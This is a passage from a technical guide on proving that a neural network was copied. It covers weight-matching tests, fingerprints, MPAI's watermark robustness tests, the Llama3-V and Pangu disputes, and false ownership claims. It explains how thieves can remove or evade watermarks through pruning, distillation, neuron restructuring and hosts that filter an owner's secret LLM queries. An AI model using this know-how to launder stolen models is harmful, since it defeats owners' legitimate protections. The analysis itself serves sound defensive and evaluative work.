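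A thief can defeat the basic test by reordering the copied model's neurons. Zhu and colleagues therefore developed a second version for networks in which each neuron has two sets of incoming weights, which must move together when the neuron is moved. The test pairs the neurons twice, once using each set, and checks whether the two pairings agree.

This version has no mathematical guarantee, but its results for the 141 unrelated pairs were spread evenly between 0 and 1, as true p-values would be. In the networks trained on the same data, its value fell from 0.81 to 0.03 during training. One value of 0.03 among many isn't alarming, but training stopped after only 18 billion tokens, so a longer trial would be useful.

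### Aligning the embedding tables

Zhang and Goldstein calculate a p-value from the embedding tables, using only the tokens that both models have. They look for the rotation that best turns one table into the other. If one model descends from the other, this rotation should be close to a simple reordering of the columns. If the models are unrelated, it should look random. They measure how close it is with a score *c*, which is at most *n*, the number of columns. The p-value is then approximately

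*n*! × e^(−*c*²/2)

The factor *n*! accounts for the number of possible reorderings. With 896 columns, the score must exceed about 102 to be meaningful.

This makes it possible to trace a model even if its developer has replaced the tokenizer. Zhang and Goldstein took a small Qwen model, deleted its embedding table, gave it a different tokenizer and trained it again. After 1.64 billion tokens, *c* was 94.5 and the test result was negative. After 3.28 billion, *c* was 179.6 and the p-value was 10^−4750. By the end of training, the p-value had fallen to 10^−20806. The rest of the network had started from its old weights, and the new table had adapted to it as they trained together.

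Such tiny p-values rule out coincidence for practical purposes, but a match can have causes other than copying. One is a shared random seed, the number that determines a model's starting weights. Zhang and Goldstein trained four small models, using two seeds and two sets of data. The models matched whenever they had the same seed, even if their data differed. Two developers who use the same architecture, software and seed could therefore fail an independence test without either having seen the other's model. This is unlikely for a large model, but training logs should be enough to check whether it happened.

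A much more common cause is a shared parent, such as a public image network that both the company and the app's makers fine-tuned. Neither research team's test can show whether one model descends from the other or both descend from a third.

The company could also subtract the public network's weights from those of both models and compare the differences. Similar photographs might change both models in similar ways, so it should fine-tune the public network several times on separate sets of vine photographs to create control models. If the app's changes resemble the company's far more than the controls' changes do, a shared parent is no longer a good explanation. The company still needs dated provenance records to show which model came first.

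### Looking for a classifier's boundaries

Without the suspect model's weights, the company can test that model on pictures near its own classifier's decision boundaries, as in IPGuard, a 2021 method by Cao and colleagues. Lukas and colleagues' conferrable adversarial examples, from the same year, are pictures changed slightly to mislead a classifier and its extracted copies but not independently trained classifiers. They are particularly useful when someone has copied the model through its public interface.

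It is hard to decide how close to the boundary the pictures should be. Fine-tuning shifts the boundary slightly, so a copy may no longer give the expected answer to a picture that lies very close to it. A picture farther away is more likely to get the same answer from an unrelated classifier. Yang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting Deep Neural Networks for Ownership Protection*, calculate a suitable distance:

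1. Choose a training photograph that the classifier identifies with high confidence.
2. Find the smallest change, *δ*, that makes the classifier give a different answer.
3. Multiply this change by a number *τ* greater than 1, so that the picture lies a little beyond the boundary.
4. Save the picture and the classifier's answer.

The multiplier has to satisfy

1 + 2*ε* / (*g*|*δ*|) < *τ* < *m* / (2*L*|*δ*|)

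On the left, *ε* is how much a copyist's changes can shift the classifier's scores, and *g* is how steeply those scores change at the boundary. On the right, *m* is how strongly independent classifiers prefer the correct answer for the original photograph, and *L* is how quickly their scores can change as the picture changes. If |*δ*| is 0.5, *ε* is 0.2 and *g* is 2, the lower limit is 1.4. If *m* is 6 and *L* is 2, the upper limit is 3, so a multiplier of 2 would work. If *m* were 2, the upper limit would be 1, which is below the lower limit, and the company would have to discard the photograph.

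Nobody can measure these quantities for every possible copy and competitor, so Yang and colleagues estimate them from a group of modified copies and a group of independently trained classifiers. They also ignore the most extreme values, because including them might leave no usable pictures. The limits are therefore not guaranteed to hold for every copy or competitor.

An unrelated classifier may make the same mistake because the altered leaf looks a little like another disease. The company therefore can't calculate the false-positive rate as it would for a trigger set with random labels. It has to test the pictures on unrelated classifiers, preferably ones trained on similar photographs. If the app matches more answers than any of 50 suitable controls, the chance of this happening to an unrelated classifier is about 1 in 51. That would justify asking a court for the weights, but it wouldn't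 be enough to prove copying.

Some services return a list of numbers describing each input instead of a diagnosis. A thief can rotate, scale or shift these numbers without making them less useful. *Rotation, Scale, and Translation Resilient Black-box Fingerprinting for Intellectual Property Protection* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) therefore treats each model's outputs as a cloud of points and compares the clouds' shapes.

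### Questioning a language model

Comparing two language models' answers is an unreliable way to tell whether one derives from the other. Zhu and colleagues found that CodeLlama, which Meta made by training Llama 2 further on computer code, differs more from Llama 2 in its predictions than two independently trained models differ from each other. Unrelated models can also be alike. Zhang and Goldstein cite research showing that many models give nearly identical answers to open-ended questions.

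A better test uses controls: the owner sends the same prompts to its own model, the suspect model and many unrelated models, then checks whether the suspect agrees with the owner's model more often than the controls do. If the suspect gives the same next word as the owner's model on 620 of 1,000 prompts, while the controls do so on 480 to 540, the difference is too large to be a sampling accident. It could still come from a shared teacher or unusually similar training data, so the controls should include models that have these in common with the owner's model. Zhu and colleagues note that tests based on output similarity don't provide exact p-values.

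Choosing controls can be complicated when a model has mixed origins. *TokenPrint* (2026) calibrates its fingerprint on 32 models from nine developers. It groups DeepSeek's R1-Qwen models separately from other Qwen models because they started with Qwen's weights but were trained on DeepSeek's answers. A test of their weights should identify Qwen as the source, while a test of their behaviour might identify DeepSeek.

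The order of the training data can provide a more specific trace. Language models tend to memorize texts from late in training better than earlier ones. If the owner shuffled its texts at random and logged the order, it can check whether the suspect model assigns higher probabilities to the later ones. A model that a rival trained independently on the same texts in a different order should show no such pattern. The owner needs a complete log and some way to estimate these probabilities.

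### Innocent reasons for a match

Before it accuses anyone, the company should consider what else could explain each similarity:

| Explanation | What it can make similar | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Same public architecture | Layer sizes and other design choices | Compare the weights themselves |
| Same training data | Answers, mistakes and internal representations | Independence test; controls trained on the same data |
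| Same teacher model | Answers, mistakes and internal representations | Independence test; controls with the same teacher |
| Same public parent | Almost everything, including the weights | Compare both models with the parent; examine training records |
| Same random seed | Weights | Examine training logs |

The company also has to be sure that nobody manufactured the evidence, for example by choosing the test pictures after seeing the app's answers.

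### Llama3-V and MiniCPM

In 2024, a small team released Llama3-V, a model that answers questions about images. A post on the project page of MiniCPM, a family of Chinese models, soon accused the team of copying MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5. The two projects had nearly identical code, with some variables renamed.

The most revealing evidence was that both MiniCPM and Llama3-V could read rare ancient Chinese characters. MiniCPM's developers had trained their model on unpublished images of these characters. Llama3-V's developers at first said they had used only MiniCPM's tokenizer, but in June two of them apologised publicly and the team withdrew the model.

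Both models used Meta's Llama 3, which could explain many of their similarities. But Llama 3 processed only text, so it couldn't explain their ability to read characters in pictures. Shared public data was also an unlikely explanation, because the training images were private. The character test alone didn't completely rule out extraction, since someone with similar pictures could have collected MiniCPM's answers. The matching code made direct copying more likely, and the apology largely settled the question.

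An owner can prepare for such a dispute by keeping some unusual training data private. But Zhang and Goldstein warn that this kind of test depends heavily on the chosen prompts, which outsiders may not have access to.

### Pangu and Qwen

The dispute over Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE was harder to resolve. In July 2025, Yoon and colleagues, writing as the "Honest AGI Community", alleged that Huawei had built the model from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. Pangu is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parts for each input. Developers can make one by copying an ordinary model's layers several times and continuing to train, which is called upcycling.

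Yoon and colleagues measured the standard deviation of the weights in four kinds of attention matrix, which help a model relate words to one another. For each kind, they plotted the values layer by layer, adjusted the curves to a common scale and calculated the correlation between different models' curves. The correlations between Pangu and Qwen ranged from 0.867 to 0.973, with an average of 0.927. In a comparison of 12 models, most pairs scored between 0.3 and 0.7. Pangu and Qwen also had very similar curves for other parts of their networks.

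The method had worked on models with a known history, including one that Qwen's own developers had upcycled, and its good results on LeaFBench also support it. However, some pairs within the Qwen family scored as high as 0.9, so 0.927 was less exceptional than it appears when compared with most pairs. Neighbouring layers also tend to have similar values, so a curve with dozens of layers provides much less independent evidence than dozens of separate measurements would.

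More importantly, the correlation doesn't show whether the models started from the same weights. It makes coincidence less likely, but similar architectures and training settings could also explain it. The paper also goes beyond its evidence when it suggests that Pangu's main contributors probably knew of misconduct. It contains careless errors, such as giving the amount of Pangu's training data as 13 trillion tokens in one passage and 15 trillion in another.

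Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab denied the allegation that month. It said it had developed and trained the model on Huawei's Ascend chips and had not built it by further training another company's model. It acknowledged using some open-source code and said it had followed the licences. Zhang and Goldstein still described the model's origin as unclear in the February 2026 version of their paper.

Huawei and Alibaba both released their models' weights, so outsiders can apply stronger tests. Pangu's different tokenizer needn't prevent such tests, as the experiment with the small Qwen model showed. A match in the embedding tables or the order of the neurons would be much harder to explain by similar training methods. Proof that Pangu descends from Qwen2.5-14B wouldn't by itself establish infringement, because Alibaba released that model under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets others modify and redistribute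 it if they keep the required notices. The dispute would then be about whether Huawei had given proper credit and described the model's origin truthfully.

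## Testing whether a mark survives changes to the model

Whoever takes the vine-leaf classifier will probably change it, either to hide where it came from or to make it run on a phone. The company therefore needs to know which changes its evidence would survive. A supplier's claim that a watermark is "robust" means little unless the supplier lists the changes it tried and explains how it counted failures.

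### The standard test

IEEE adopted version 1 of MPAI's test procedure as IEEE 3309-2026. Version 1.1, published in MPAI's *Neural Network Traceability*, tests a watermark like this:

1. Train M networks without a watermark.
2. Choose D payloads and make D marked copies of each network, one for each payload. With the unmarked originals, this gives M × (D + 1) networks.
3. Apply one kind of change, at one strength, to all of them.
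4. Run the detector on every changed network. Count the false positives (unmarked networks that it reports as marked) and the false negatives (marked networks that it misses).
5. Run the decoder and calculate the symbol error rate, which is the share of the payload that it gets wrong.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 for other strengths and other kinds of change.

MPAI lists seven changes:

| Change | Range |
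|---|---|
| Adding random noise to the weights | Standard deviation of 0.1 to 0.3 times that of the layer's weights, in one layer or more |
| Pruning the smallest weights | 1% to 90% of every layer, or up to 99.99% of a single layer |
| Pruning weights at random | 1% to 10% |
| Quantisation | From 32 bits per weight down to 2 |
| Fine-tuning | Up to half as many epochs (passes through the training data) as the original training |
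| Distillation | 10,000 to 1,000,000 examples, for 1 to 100 epochs |
| Adding further watermarks | 2 to 4 |

The tester runs only the changes that one of the parties asks for. A supplier could ask for only light pruning, then truthfully report that its watermark had passed the standard test. The procedure also doesn't require the tester to record how well the changed networks perform, so a result may come from a network that works too poorly to be worth stealing.

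MPAI assumes that the choice of secret key doesn't affect a method's performance. This is doubtful for the keys of 0s and 1s that MPAI allows for weight marks, because with such a key an unrelated network can match nearly all of a badly chosen mark.

### How the test counts errors

Suppose the company trains ten networks and uses nine payloads, which gives 90 marked networks and ten unmarked ones. MPAI divides the number of false positives by all 100 networks, although only the ten unmarked ones can produce any. A detector that reports a mark in every network would therefore score 10%, even though its real false-positive rate is 100%. With 99 payloads, it would score 1%. With D payloads, the worst possible score is 1/(D + 1), so a tester can improve the result just by adding payloads.

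The symbol error rate has a similar problem. MPAI averages it over all 100 networks, but ten of them have no payload to recover. On those ten, a decoder of binary payloads would get about half the bits wrong, whichever payload the tester compared its output with, so even a flawless decoder would have an average error rate of about 5%.

Dividing the false positives by ten would correct the rate, but ten networks are too few to establish it. If the true false-positive rate is *f*, the chance of seeing no false positives in ten independent tests is

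(1 − *f*)¹⁰

This equals 5% when *f* is about 26%. A perfect result on ten networks is so weak that, at 95% confidence, it is compatible with a detector that wrongly flags a quarter of honest developers' networks. To rule out a rate above 1%, the company would need to test 299 unmarked networks without a false positive. When the owner draws the keys or labels at random, calculating the rate, as in the earlier examples, takes much less work, and the unmarked networks are needed only to catch mistakes in the calculation or the software.

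MPAI's test for fingerprints has a bigger gap, because it can't show how often the method would attribute an outsider's network to the owner. The tester takes the fingerprints of a set of networks, changes those networks, and checks whether the matching software still pairs each one with its original. Every network in the test has a correct match in the database, so the test can reveal confusion only between networks in the set.

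### MPAI's results for marks in the weights

MPAI's February 2026 specification, *Neural Network Watermarking*, reports results for three methods on two classifiers, VGG16 and ResNet8, which each sort photographs into ten classes.

The mark that Uchida's method writes into the weights did best. MPAI read it without a single wrong bit after every test of noise, fine-tuning, quantisation and pruning, even when 90% of the weights had been removed. But pruning that much raised VGG16's classification error by 763%. Quantising the weights to two bits raised it by 765%, which suggests that the error had reached a ceiling. A classifier that guesses among ten classes is wrong 90% of the time. VGG16's error would reach that level if it started at about 10%, and ResNet8's, which rose by 372%, would reach it from about 19%.

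A thief needs a working classifier, so it doesn't matter much whether the mark survives in one that is no more accurate than guessing. The mark probably survived because pruning removes the smallest weights, which contribute least to the sums that encode the mark's bits. A different attack might damage the mark more and the classifier less.

The milder settings are better evidence that the mark survives, because it stayed intact in a classifier that someone could still sell. Pruning half of VGG16's weights raised its error by a relative 10.9%, for example from 10% to about 11%. Using four-bit weights raised it by 9.4%.

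The fine-tuning test was too mild to show much about whether the mark survives. MPAI continued training for up to ten epochs, and the classification error changed by 0% in every test of this mark. The weights moved very little, judging by the correlations for MPAI's No-Constraint method. For a mark inserted at the start of ResNet8's original training, the correlation fell to about 0.71 during that training, and ten more epochs reduced it by only 0.001. MPAI inserted some marks as late as the 90th epoch, so its own range allows at least 45 epochs of fine-tuning. A thief who adapts the leaf classifier to another country's vines would also use new photographs and might change the weights faster.

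### MPAI's results for trigger sets

Trigger sets were easier to damage. The table shows how many triggers still got the chosen label and how much the classification error changed:

| Change | VGG16: triggers matched | VGG16: change in error | ResNet8: triggers matched | ResNet8: change in error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise, 0.1 times the weights' spread | 100% | 0.6% | 77% | 13% |
| Noise, equal to the weights' spread | 9% | 597% | 8% | 264% |
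| 20% pruned | 100% | 2% | 95% | 16% |
| 50% pruned | 93% | 15% | 30% | 161% |
| 90% pruned | 14% | 682% | 10% | 273% |
| Four-bit weights | 99% | 10% | 54% | 39% |
| Two-bit weights | 12% | 683% | 12% | 249% |

MPAI's results for pruning on VGG16 have the two columns swapped, since a network can't match 682% of its triggers. MPAI also says the mark survived every level of noise, but some of the match rates were only 8% or 9%, which an unmarked ten-class network would reach by chance.

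MPAI concludes that all three methods lose the mark only after the network's performance drops. The table supports this for the changes MPAI tried. On ResNet8, the mark fell below the 40% threshold only after the classifier had become much worse. With 100 triggers, even the 30% match after pruning half the weights would be strong evidence, since an unrelated ten-class network would match 30 or more about once in 40 million tries.

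### The 5% level and the 0.018 threshold

MPAI's No-Constraint method, which marks secretly selected weights, always passed the tests of noise, fine-tuning, quantisation and pruning, but only at the lenient 5% significance level discussed earlier. At that level, if the company checked 200 apps, one of which contained its classifier, it would expect to flag that app and about ten others. Each flagged app would therefore have only about a 9% chance of containing the classifier.

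The threshold in MPAI's overwriting test, which inserts a second mark over part of the first, is even more lenient. MPAI gives 0.018 as the correlation that is significant at the 5% level. But its robustness tests used 512 marked weights, for which chance correlations have a standard deviation of about 0.044. The correct threshold is therefore about 0.073 (1.645 × 0.044), or about 0.087 (1.96 × 0.044) if the test also counts negative correlations. An unrelated model would exceed 0.018 about 34% of the time. A threshold of 0.018 would suit a mark of roughly 8,000 to 12,000 weights.

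The mistake matters most when the correlation is low, as it may be after a second mark has replaced many of the same weights. In the other tests, the lowest correlation was 0.61, so the stricter threshold of 0.3 suggested earlier would still have detected every mark.

The correlations also suggest that the marked weights may be easy to find. If the marked values were of ordinary size, noise as large as the ordinary weights should reduce their correlation to about 0.71. On VGG16, the correlation stayed between 0.996 and 0.998, which would require the marked values to be spread more than ten times as widely as the rest of the layer. Anyone who plotted the weights might notice them. MPAI's test of "imperceptibility" wouldn't reveal this, because it measures only how the mark affects the network's performance.

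### Threats missing from the list

ETSI lists several threats to watermarks that MPAI's procedure doesn't cover, and MPAI's 2026 results leave out some that it does:

| Threat | In MPAI's procedure | In MPAI's 2026 results |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Yes | All three methods |
| Pruning | Yes | All three methods |
| Pruning followed by fine-tuning | Separately, not combined | No |
| Distillation | Yes | No |
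| Adding further watermarks | Yes | No-Constraint method only |
| Restructuring the network without changing its answers | No | No |
| Detecting and removing backdoors | No | No |
| Customers averaging their copies | No | No |
| A service recognising the owner's queries | No | No |

MPAI says it tested overwriting on all three methods but reports figures for only one. The missing result matters for Uchida's method. *RIGA* (2019), which presents a different weight mark, cites earlier work by Wang and Kerschbaum in which overwriting easily removed Uchida's mark.

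Distillation would probably have produced the worst results, because a distilled copy doesn't inherit a mark in the weights and usually doesn't learn the trigger set either. Fingerprints can survive distillation in principle, because they depend on the model's behaviour, but Yang and colleagues found that they survived it poorly. The team compared their boundary-based method with six others on image classifiers. For the main evaluation, they made 120 copies of a protected classifier, 20 for each of six kinds of change, and trained 120 independent classifiers. They measured the probability that a randomly chosen copy would match more of the fingerprint than a randomly chosen independent classifier would. A score of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

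| Change | Weakest method | Strongest method |
|---|---|---|
| Pruning | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| Fine-tuning | 0.658 | 0.979 |
| Pruning, then fine-tuning | 0.638 | 0.989 |
| Training on deliberately misleading pictures | 0.616 | 0.983 |
| Distillation | 0.554 | 0.756 |
| Pruning, then distillation | 0.543 | 0.689 |

All seven methods score nearly perfectly if the tester only prunes the copies. Yang and colleagues' own method had the best score for distillation, 0.756, but they had used some distilled copies to choose its test pictures. That score means that about a quarter of the time, the method would rate an innocent classifier as more like a copy than a real copy. For an owner worried about extraction, the distillation result is the one to ask for.

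### Tests by people trying to remove the mark

Most of MPAI's changes are ones an engineer might make for ordinary reasons. A determined thief can choose whichever change works best against a particular mark, or combine several. *SoK* (Lukas, Jiang and colleagues, 2021), presented at a major security conference in 2022, is the best-known comparison of marks against this kind of attacker. It tested 11 watermarking schemes, including Uchida's weight marks, Adi's trigger sets, DAWN's service-side marks, entangled watermarks and DeepMarks.

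One definition of robustness uses a game between a thief and a model's owner. The thief changes a marked model. The owner then receives either the changed copy or an unrelated model, with equal probability, and checks it for the mark. The thief wins if the check is right no more than about half the time and the copy is still about as accurate as the original. This definition penalises false positives as well as missed marks, because otherwise a detector that flagged every model as marked would count as perfectly robust.

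Lukas and colleagues used a ten-class dataset and ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. They let the owner and the thief each choose their best settings from a range. The thief had labels for at most a third of the training data, since someone with much more could train a model without stealing one. The researchers set no limit on computing time but recorded how long each attack took.

Each of the 11 schemes failed against at least one attack. No single attack removed every mark, but combinations of attacks did, and the copies stayed accurate. This is a serious problem for a test procedure that applies one change at a time. Some of the successful methods weren't designed to remove watermarks, so the designers of the marks hadn't tested against them.

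*Evaluating the Robustness of Trigger Set-Based Watermarks Embedded in Deep Neural Networks* (2021) covers image classifiers and schemes published by about 2020, so it doesn't show how newer marks would perform. It reports that marks in networks with 100 or more classes generally withstood its attacks, because removing them tended to reduce accuracy much more than in networks with fewer classes. A result on ten classes, such as MPAI's, may therefore be a poor guide for a classifier with many more. The paper recommends testing with attacks adapted to the particular scheme, since weak attacks make a mark look stronger than it is.

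*SEW* (2026) tests trigger-set marks against six removal methods and suggests why some marks resist removal better than others. Several of these methods try to reconstruct the secret trigger from the network, and a rough approximation is enough if the network also responds to it. SEW trains the network to respond only to inputs very close to the real trigger, which made the reconstructions useless in its tests on a ten-class dataset.

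More aggressive settings removed marks better but also made the classifier less accurate. One older scheme held up well even though it responded to rough approximations of its triggers, because it greatly strengthens the network's most important weights. A trigger set can therefore be protected without relying on precision. Very precise triggers might also stop working if a service compresses or blurs every incoming picture.

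### Restructuring that leaves the answers unchanged

*Rethinking White-Box Watermarks on Deep Learning Models under Neural Structural Obfuscation* (2023), by Yan and colleagues, cast doubt on almost all white-box marks with a different kind of attack. It showed that a thief can add redundant neurons whose effects cancel out or are zero. The network gives exactly the same answers as before, so the thief loses no accuracy and needs no training data.

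Adding neurons to a layer changes its size and moves the mark out of the positions that the owner's software checks, though the mark is in a sense still there. Most of the leading white-box schemes had no procedure for a layer of the wrong size. A watermark could therefore pass every test on MPAI's list and still fail against a change that has no downside for the thief.

Jiang, Yu and colleagues replied in *Why Neural Structural Obfuscation Can't Kill White-Box Watermarks for Good!* (March 2026). They argue that the attack leaves traces because the added neurons have to cancel out everywhere the network uses them. Their software identifies the redundant neurons from the network's responses to test inputs, then rebuilds a compact network that gives the same answers.

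They tested it with nine watermarking schemes on four network designs. They added 20% more neurons to each eligible layer in the main tests and 50% in others, and also reordered and rescaled the neurons. After these changes, the bits read from the network matched the owner's marks roughly half the time, as expected by chance. After the repair, the match returned to its original level in every case. The repair usually took less than a minute and did not change unaltered networks.

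The claim of full recovery depends on having a clean copy of the original model. Jiang and colleagues use this copy to confirm that the repaired weights match the original, apart from the order and scale of the neurons. They also report how well each mark could be read from the repaired network without the clean copy, and most of these scores are still close to 0.5. For Uchida's mark on ResNet-18, they ranged from 0.43 to 0.60, compared with 0.45 to 0.61 before the repair. Only the RIGA mark remained readable throughout, with scores from 0.90 to 0.99. For most schemes, the difference after repair without the clean copy looks like chance, although the paper says these scores typically improve.

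Needing the original model isn't a serious problem, because an owner normally has it. But if the repaired weights match the original neuron by neuron, that match is already very strong evidence of a common origin, and the watermark mainly adds a link to a particular owner or customer.

In their main tests, Jiang and colleagues used only MNIST, a simple collection of handwritten digits, and attacks that left the network's answers unchanged. A thief who restructured the network and then fine-tuned it would disturb the exact relationships that the repair relies on. The method also doesn't carry its corrections through attention layers, which language models depend on. The 2023 attack therefore no longer proves that white-box marks are useless, but Jiang and colleagues haven't shown that the marks are safe against someone who combines that attack with other changes.

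Another approach is to measure something that restructuring can't alter. *SELF* (2025) fingerprints language models using eigenvalues and the closely related singular values, which some methods described earlier also use. The paper proves that certain rearrangements leave the fingerprint unchanged and confirms this on a model with 1.3 billion weights. It also tests fine-tuning meant to move the fingerprint away from the original or towards that of an unrelated model. These attempts badly damaged the model and changed the fingerprint only a little.

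### Language models and hosts who know the method

The owner of a language model often has only black-box access to a suspected copy, through a service that the suspected thief controls. Nasery, Contente and colleagues (2025), in *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?*, tested ten black-box methods in this situation. Most insert secret prompts and replies, so they are watermarks in the sense used here. One of the ten was Nasery's earlier method, developed with other colleagues, which uses unusual but sensible replies.

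In these tests, the host has the stolen weights and knows how the method works, but doesn't know the secret prompts. It has no other model of the same quality, or it wouldn't need the stolen one. It tries to make the owner's queries fail while still giving its customers good answers. Nasery and colleagues embedded 16 or 128 secret prompt-response pairs in Llama and Qwen models with about one or eight billion weights, and measured the effect on customers with four standard benchmarks.

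In the paper's summary table, 100% of the owner's queries failed for eight of the ten methods, 94% for a method that teaches the model fictitious facts, and 65% for one that marks answers on a chosen subject. The abstract's claim that the attacks bypass all ten methods completely is therefore too strong. The detailed results also vary with how strictly the owner compares the answers. When the owner accepted the secret reply anywhere in the answer, about 95% of queries failed for Chain & Hash and about 90% for another method. The loss of quality was often below 5% but reached about 10% for some methods.

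The attacks exploited four weaknesses:

- The owner expects an exact reply.
- The model is unusually certain of that reply.
- The secret prompt looks unnatural.
- A statistical mark leaks into ordinary answers.

In the method that marks answers on a chosen subject, the mark also leaked into texts on other subjects. About 35% of those texts showed the mark at a level that only 1% of unmarked texts should reach.

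An owner can still have a strong case when most of the secret queries fail. If 95% of 128 queries fail, about six still produce the secret reply. Suppose an unrelated model has a one-in-1,000 chance of giving each secret reply. It would match six or more in about one of every 205 million such tests. With only 16 pairs of prompts and replies, the owner would expect at most one match. A large supply of secret prompts therefore helps against a partly successful attack, but not against one that suppresses every reply.

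Whether a mark survives depends heavily on how much the attacker knows about it. *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection* (2025) presents a fingerprint based on which of two words a model prefers after a secret prompt, and tests it against three kinds of attacker. An attacker who knew the prompts and word pairs could escape detection completely. One who knew the method and its settings, but not the word pairs, was much less successful. When the attacker knew only the general idea, the owner could still identify nearly all the copies.

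These results are encouraging as long as the prompts stay secret, but the owner may have to reveal them to prove its case. The tests also focused on attackers who try to change the model's preferences. The method finds its prompts by automatic search, and Nasery and colleagues say this kind of search produces odd-looking text that a host can easily filter out. The detection rate may therefore be lower on a service that screens its customers' prompts.

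### What can be proved

Experiments can only show that a mark survived the attacks someone tried. A proof could cover attacks nobody has thought of, but only under assumptions about the thief.

Whatever the marking method, someone with enough data, skill and computing power can train an equally good model and discard the marked one. *Provably Robust Watermarks for Open-Source Language Models* (2024) states this limit explicitly. All the positive results therefore assume that the thief lacks some of the data, skill or computing power that the owner has.

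Adi and colleagues argue that a thief with little time and no knowledge of the triggers cannot remove their trigger-set mark and keep the network accurate. They assume that no one can produce an accurate network from nothing in that time. They also require the mark to have a property called persistence, which means that any such removal procedure would work just as well on a useless network. The thief could then use the procedure to produce an accurate network from nothing in the same short time, which contradicts the assumption.

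The logic is sound, but real networks probably lack this property. Fine-tuning a good network is usually much easier than training a bad one. Lukas and colleagues removed this mark along with the others. They allowed unlimited computing time, so their result doesn't strictly contradict the proof, but it does suggest that it is risky to assume the mark will persist.

*The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* (2024) states the time limit precisely for classifiers in general. It measures a task's difficulty by the VC dimension, *d*, which is the largest number of examples that the available classifiers can label in every possible way. The owner can use computation proportional to *d*/*ε* to reach an error rate of *ε*. If the thief can use only *d*/100, which is too little to learn the task, a watermark exists that the thief can't reliably defeat. The theorem shows that watermarks are possible in principle,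 but it offers the vine-leaf company little practical reassurance, because a company that steals a classifier can often use far more computation than *d*/100.

*Provably Robust Watermarks for Open-Source Language Models* assumes that the thief does not have the unmarked model. The owner adds small random numbers to the biases of the model's last layer, which makes each possible next word slightly more or less likely. The thief can see the marked model and knows that the original biases are close to the marked ones, but does not know which were raised and which were lowered.

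A rough calculation shows why this helps. Suppose there are *n* biases and the owner's change has length *s*. If the thief makes a change of length *L* in a random direction, only about *L*/√*n* of it lies along the owner's direction, so *L* has to be around *s*√*n* to cancel the mark. With 100,000 biases, the thief's change must be about 316 times as large as the owner's, which would probably ruin the text. The paper proves a trade-off of this kind, in which the altered model's text either still has the watermark or is of low quality.

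The proof requires the thief's uncertainty to follow a normal distribution centred on the marked model. This condition fails if the thief can get the unmarked version. For example, if a company marks its own copy of a public model, anyone who downloads the original would have a good idea of where the mark is.

*Certified Neural Network Watermarks with Randomized Smoothing* (2022) limits how far the thief can move the weights. The owner checks the trigger set on many copies of the suspect model, each with different random noise added to its weights, instead of only on the model itself. A small change to the weights shifts this whole cloud of noisy copies only slightly, so the overall result can't change much. For normal noise with standard deviation *σ*, if a share *p* of the noisy copies pass a test, then after a change of length *r* the share is at least

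Φ(Φ⁻¹(*p*) − *r*/*σ*)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If 99% pass at first, at least 91% will pass after a change of length *σ*, and at least half after a change of 2.3*σ*. The guarantee holds for any change of that length, including one designed by someone who knows the triggers.

The owner needs the suspect model's weights to run this check, even though the mark is a trigger set. In the paper's experiments, longer training and higher learning rates moved the weights farther and removed the mark sooner. Distance is also a poor measure of how hard it is for a thief to change the model without harming it. Reordering a network's neurons can move its weights far beyond the guaranteed distance without changing its answers, so the owner would have to restore the original order before the guarantee could apply.

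## Settling false and competing ownership claims

Suppose the vine-leaf company's mark survives every change the app's makers made, and a court-appointed expert finds it in the app. The makers can still claim they built the classifier themselves and show the expert a mark of their own. Finding a mark proves only that someone knows a secret that fits the model, not when they chose the secret or whether they trained the model. ETSI calls attempts to exploit this limitation "ambiguity attacks".

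### How a mark can mislead

The app's makers can add their own mark to the stolen classifier by training it a little further on their own trigger set. The classifier then responds to both trigger sets, so each side can show that its mark is present.

False claimants can also present the company's mark as their own. If the company revealed its trigger set in an earlier dispute, anyone who saw the pictures can claim to have made them. ETSI warns that an attacker may even be able to reconstruct a mark from the model. Fingerprints are easier to claim falsely, because anyone who can query a model can extract similar features and use them to claim the model, as *iSeal* (2025) points out.

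A dishonest claimant may not need to alter the model to forge a mark. Neural networks give many odd answers that nobody planned, and a claimant can search for some and present them as a deliberate mark. Marks in the weights can also be forged. With Uchida's method, someone who chooses the key after seeing the weights can extract a message of their choice from an unaltered network. Yao and colleagues forged marks this way on two datasets, and every bit matched in both cases.

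### How often false claims succeeded

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) showed in *False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution* that requiring claimants to fix their evidence before the other side's model exists does not solve this problem. They surveyed 16 marking and fingerprinting schemes and tested false claims against six. In these tests, the accuser had to commit to its triggers in advance, knowing nothing about the model it would later claim.

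The accuser used adversarial examples, which are pictures altered slightly to mislead a classifier. They often also fool other classifiers for the same task, including ones that other people train later. An accuser can therefore register adversarial examples as a trigger set and later use them to falsely accuse an honest competitor.

The table shows how many of these triggers an innocent ten-class classifier matched. The classifier had a different design from the accuser's model and was trained on different pictures. The strict threshold is the lowest score of any known copy. The ordinary threshold is halfway between the strict threshold and the highest score of any known innocent model.

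| Scheme | Ordinary threshold | Strict threshold | Innocent classifier's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract images with random labels | 29.0% | 48.0% | 94.3% |
| Entangled watermarks | 32.9% | 64.0% | 69.3% |
| Almost invisible marks on pictures | 61.5% | 100% | 94.3% |
| DAWN's altered answers | 38.5% | 76.0% | 69.3% |
| Conferrable adversarial examples | 57.5% | 87.0% | 94.3% |

All five false claims passed the ordinary threshold. Liu and colleagues write that only the almost invisible marks withstood the strict threshold, but their figures show that DAWN did too in this test. The sixth scheme, which checks whether a model learned from the owner's data, uses a different scale. False claims passed both of its thresholds.

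Liu and colleagues also made false claims against Amazon's Rekognition, a commercial image-analysis service that they could only query. It matched about 68% of the triggers for the five schemes in the table, above every threshold. The accuser doesn't need a very accurate model. In the ten-class test, a model with 75% accuracy was enough to claim one with 86.3%.

Liu and colleagues assumed that the accuser has data similar to the innocent developer's. False claims may be harder to make against a classifier trained on rare, private photographs, but they did not test this.

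Honest developers can make their models harder for others to claim falsely by training them on adversarial examples. In one test, this cut the share of matching triggers from 94.3% to 32.5%, though a 32.5% match would still pass the ordinary threshold for abstract images. It also reduced accuracy from 86.3% to 83.1%. Training took 3 to 30 times as long.

### False claims based on fingerprints

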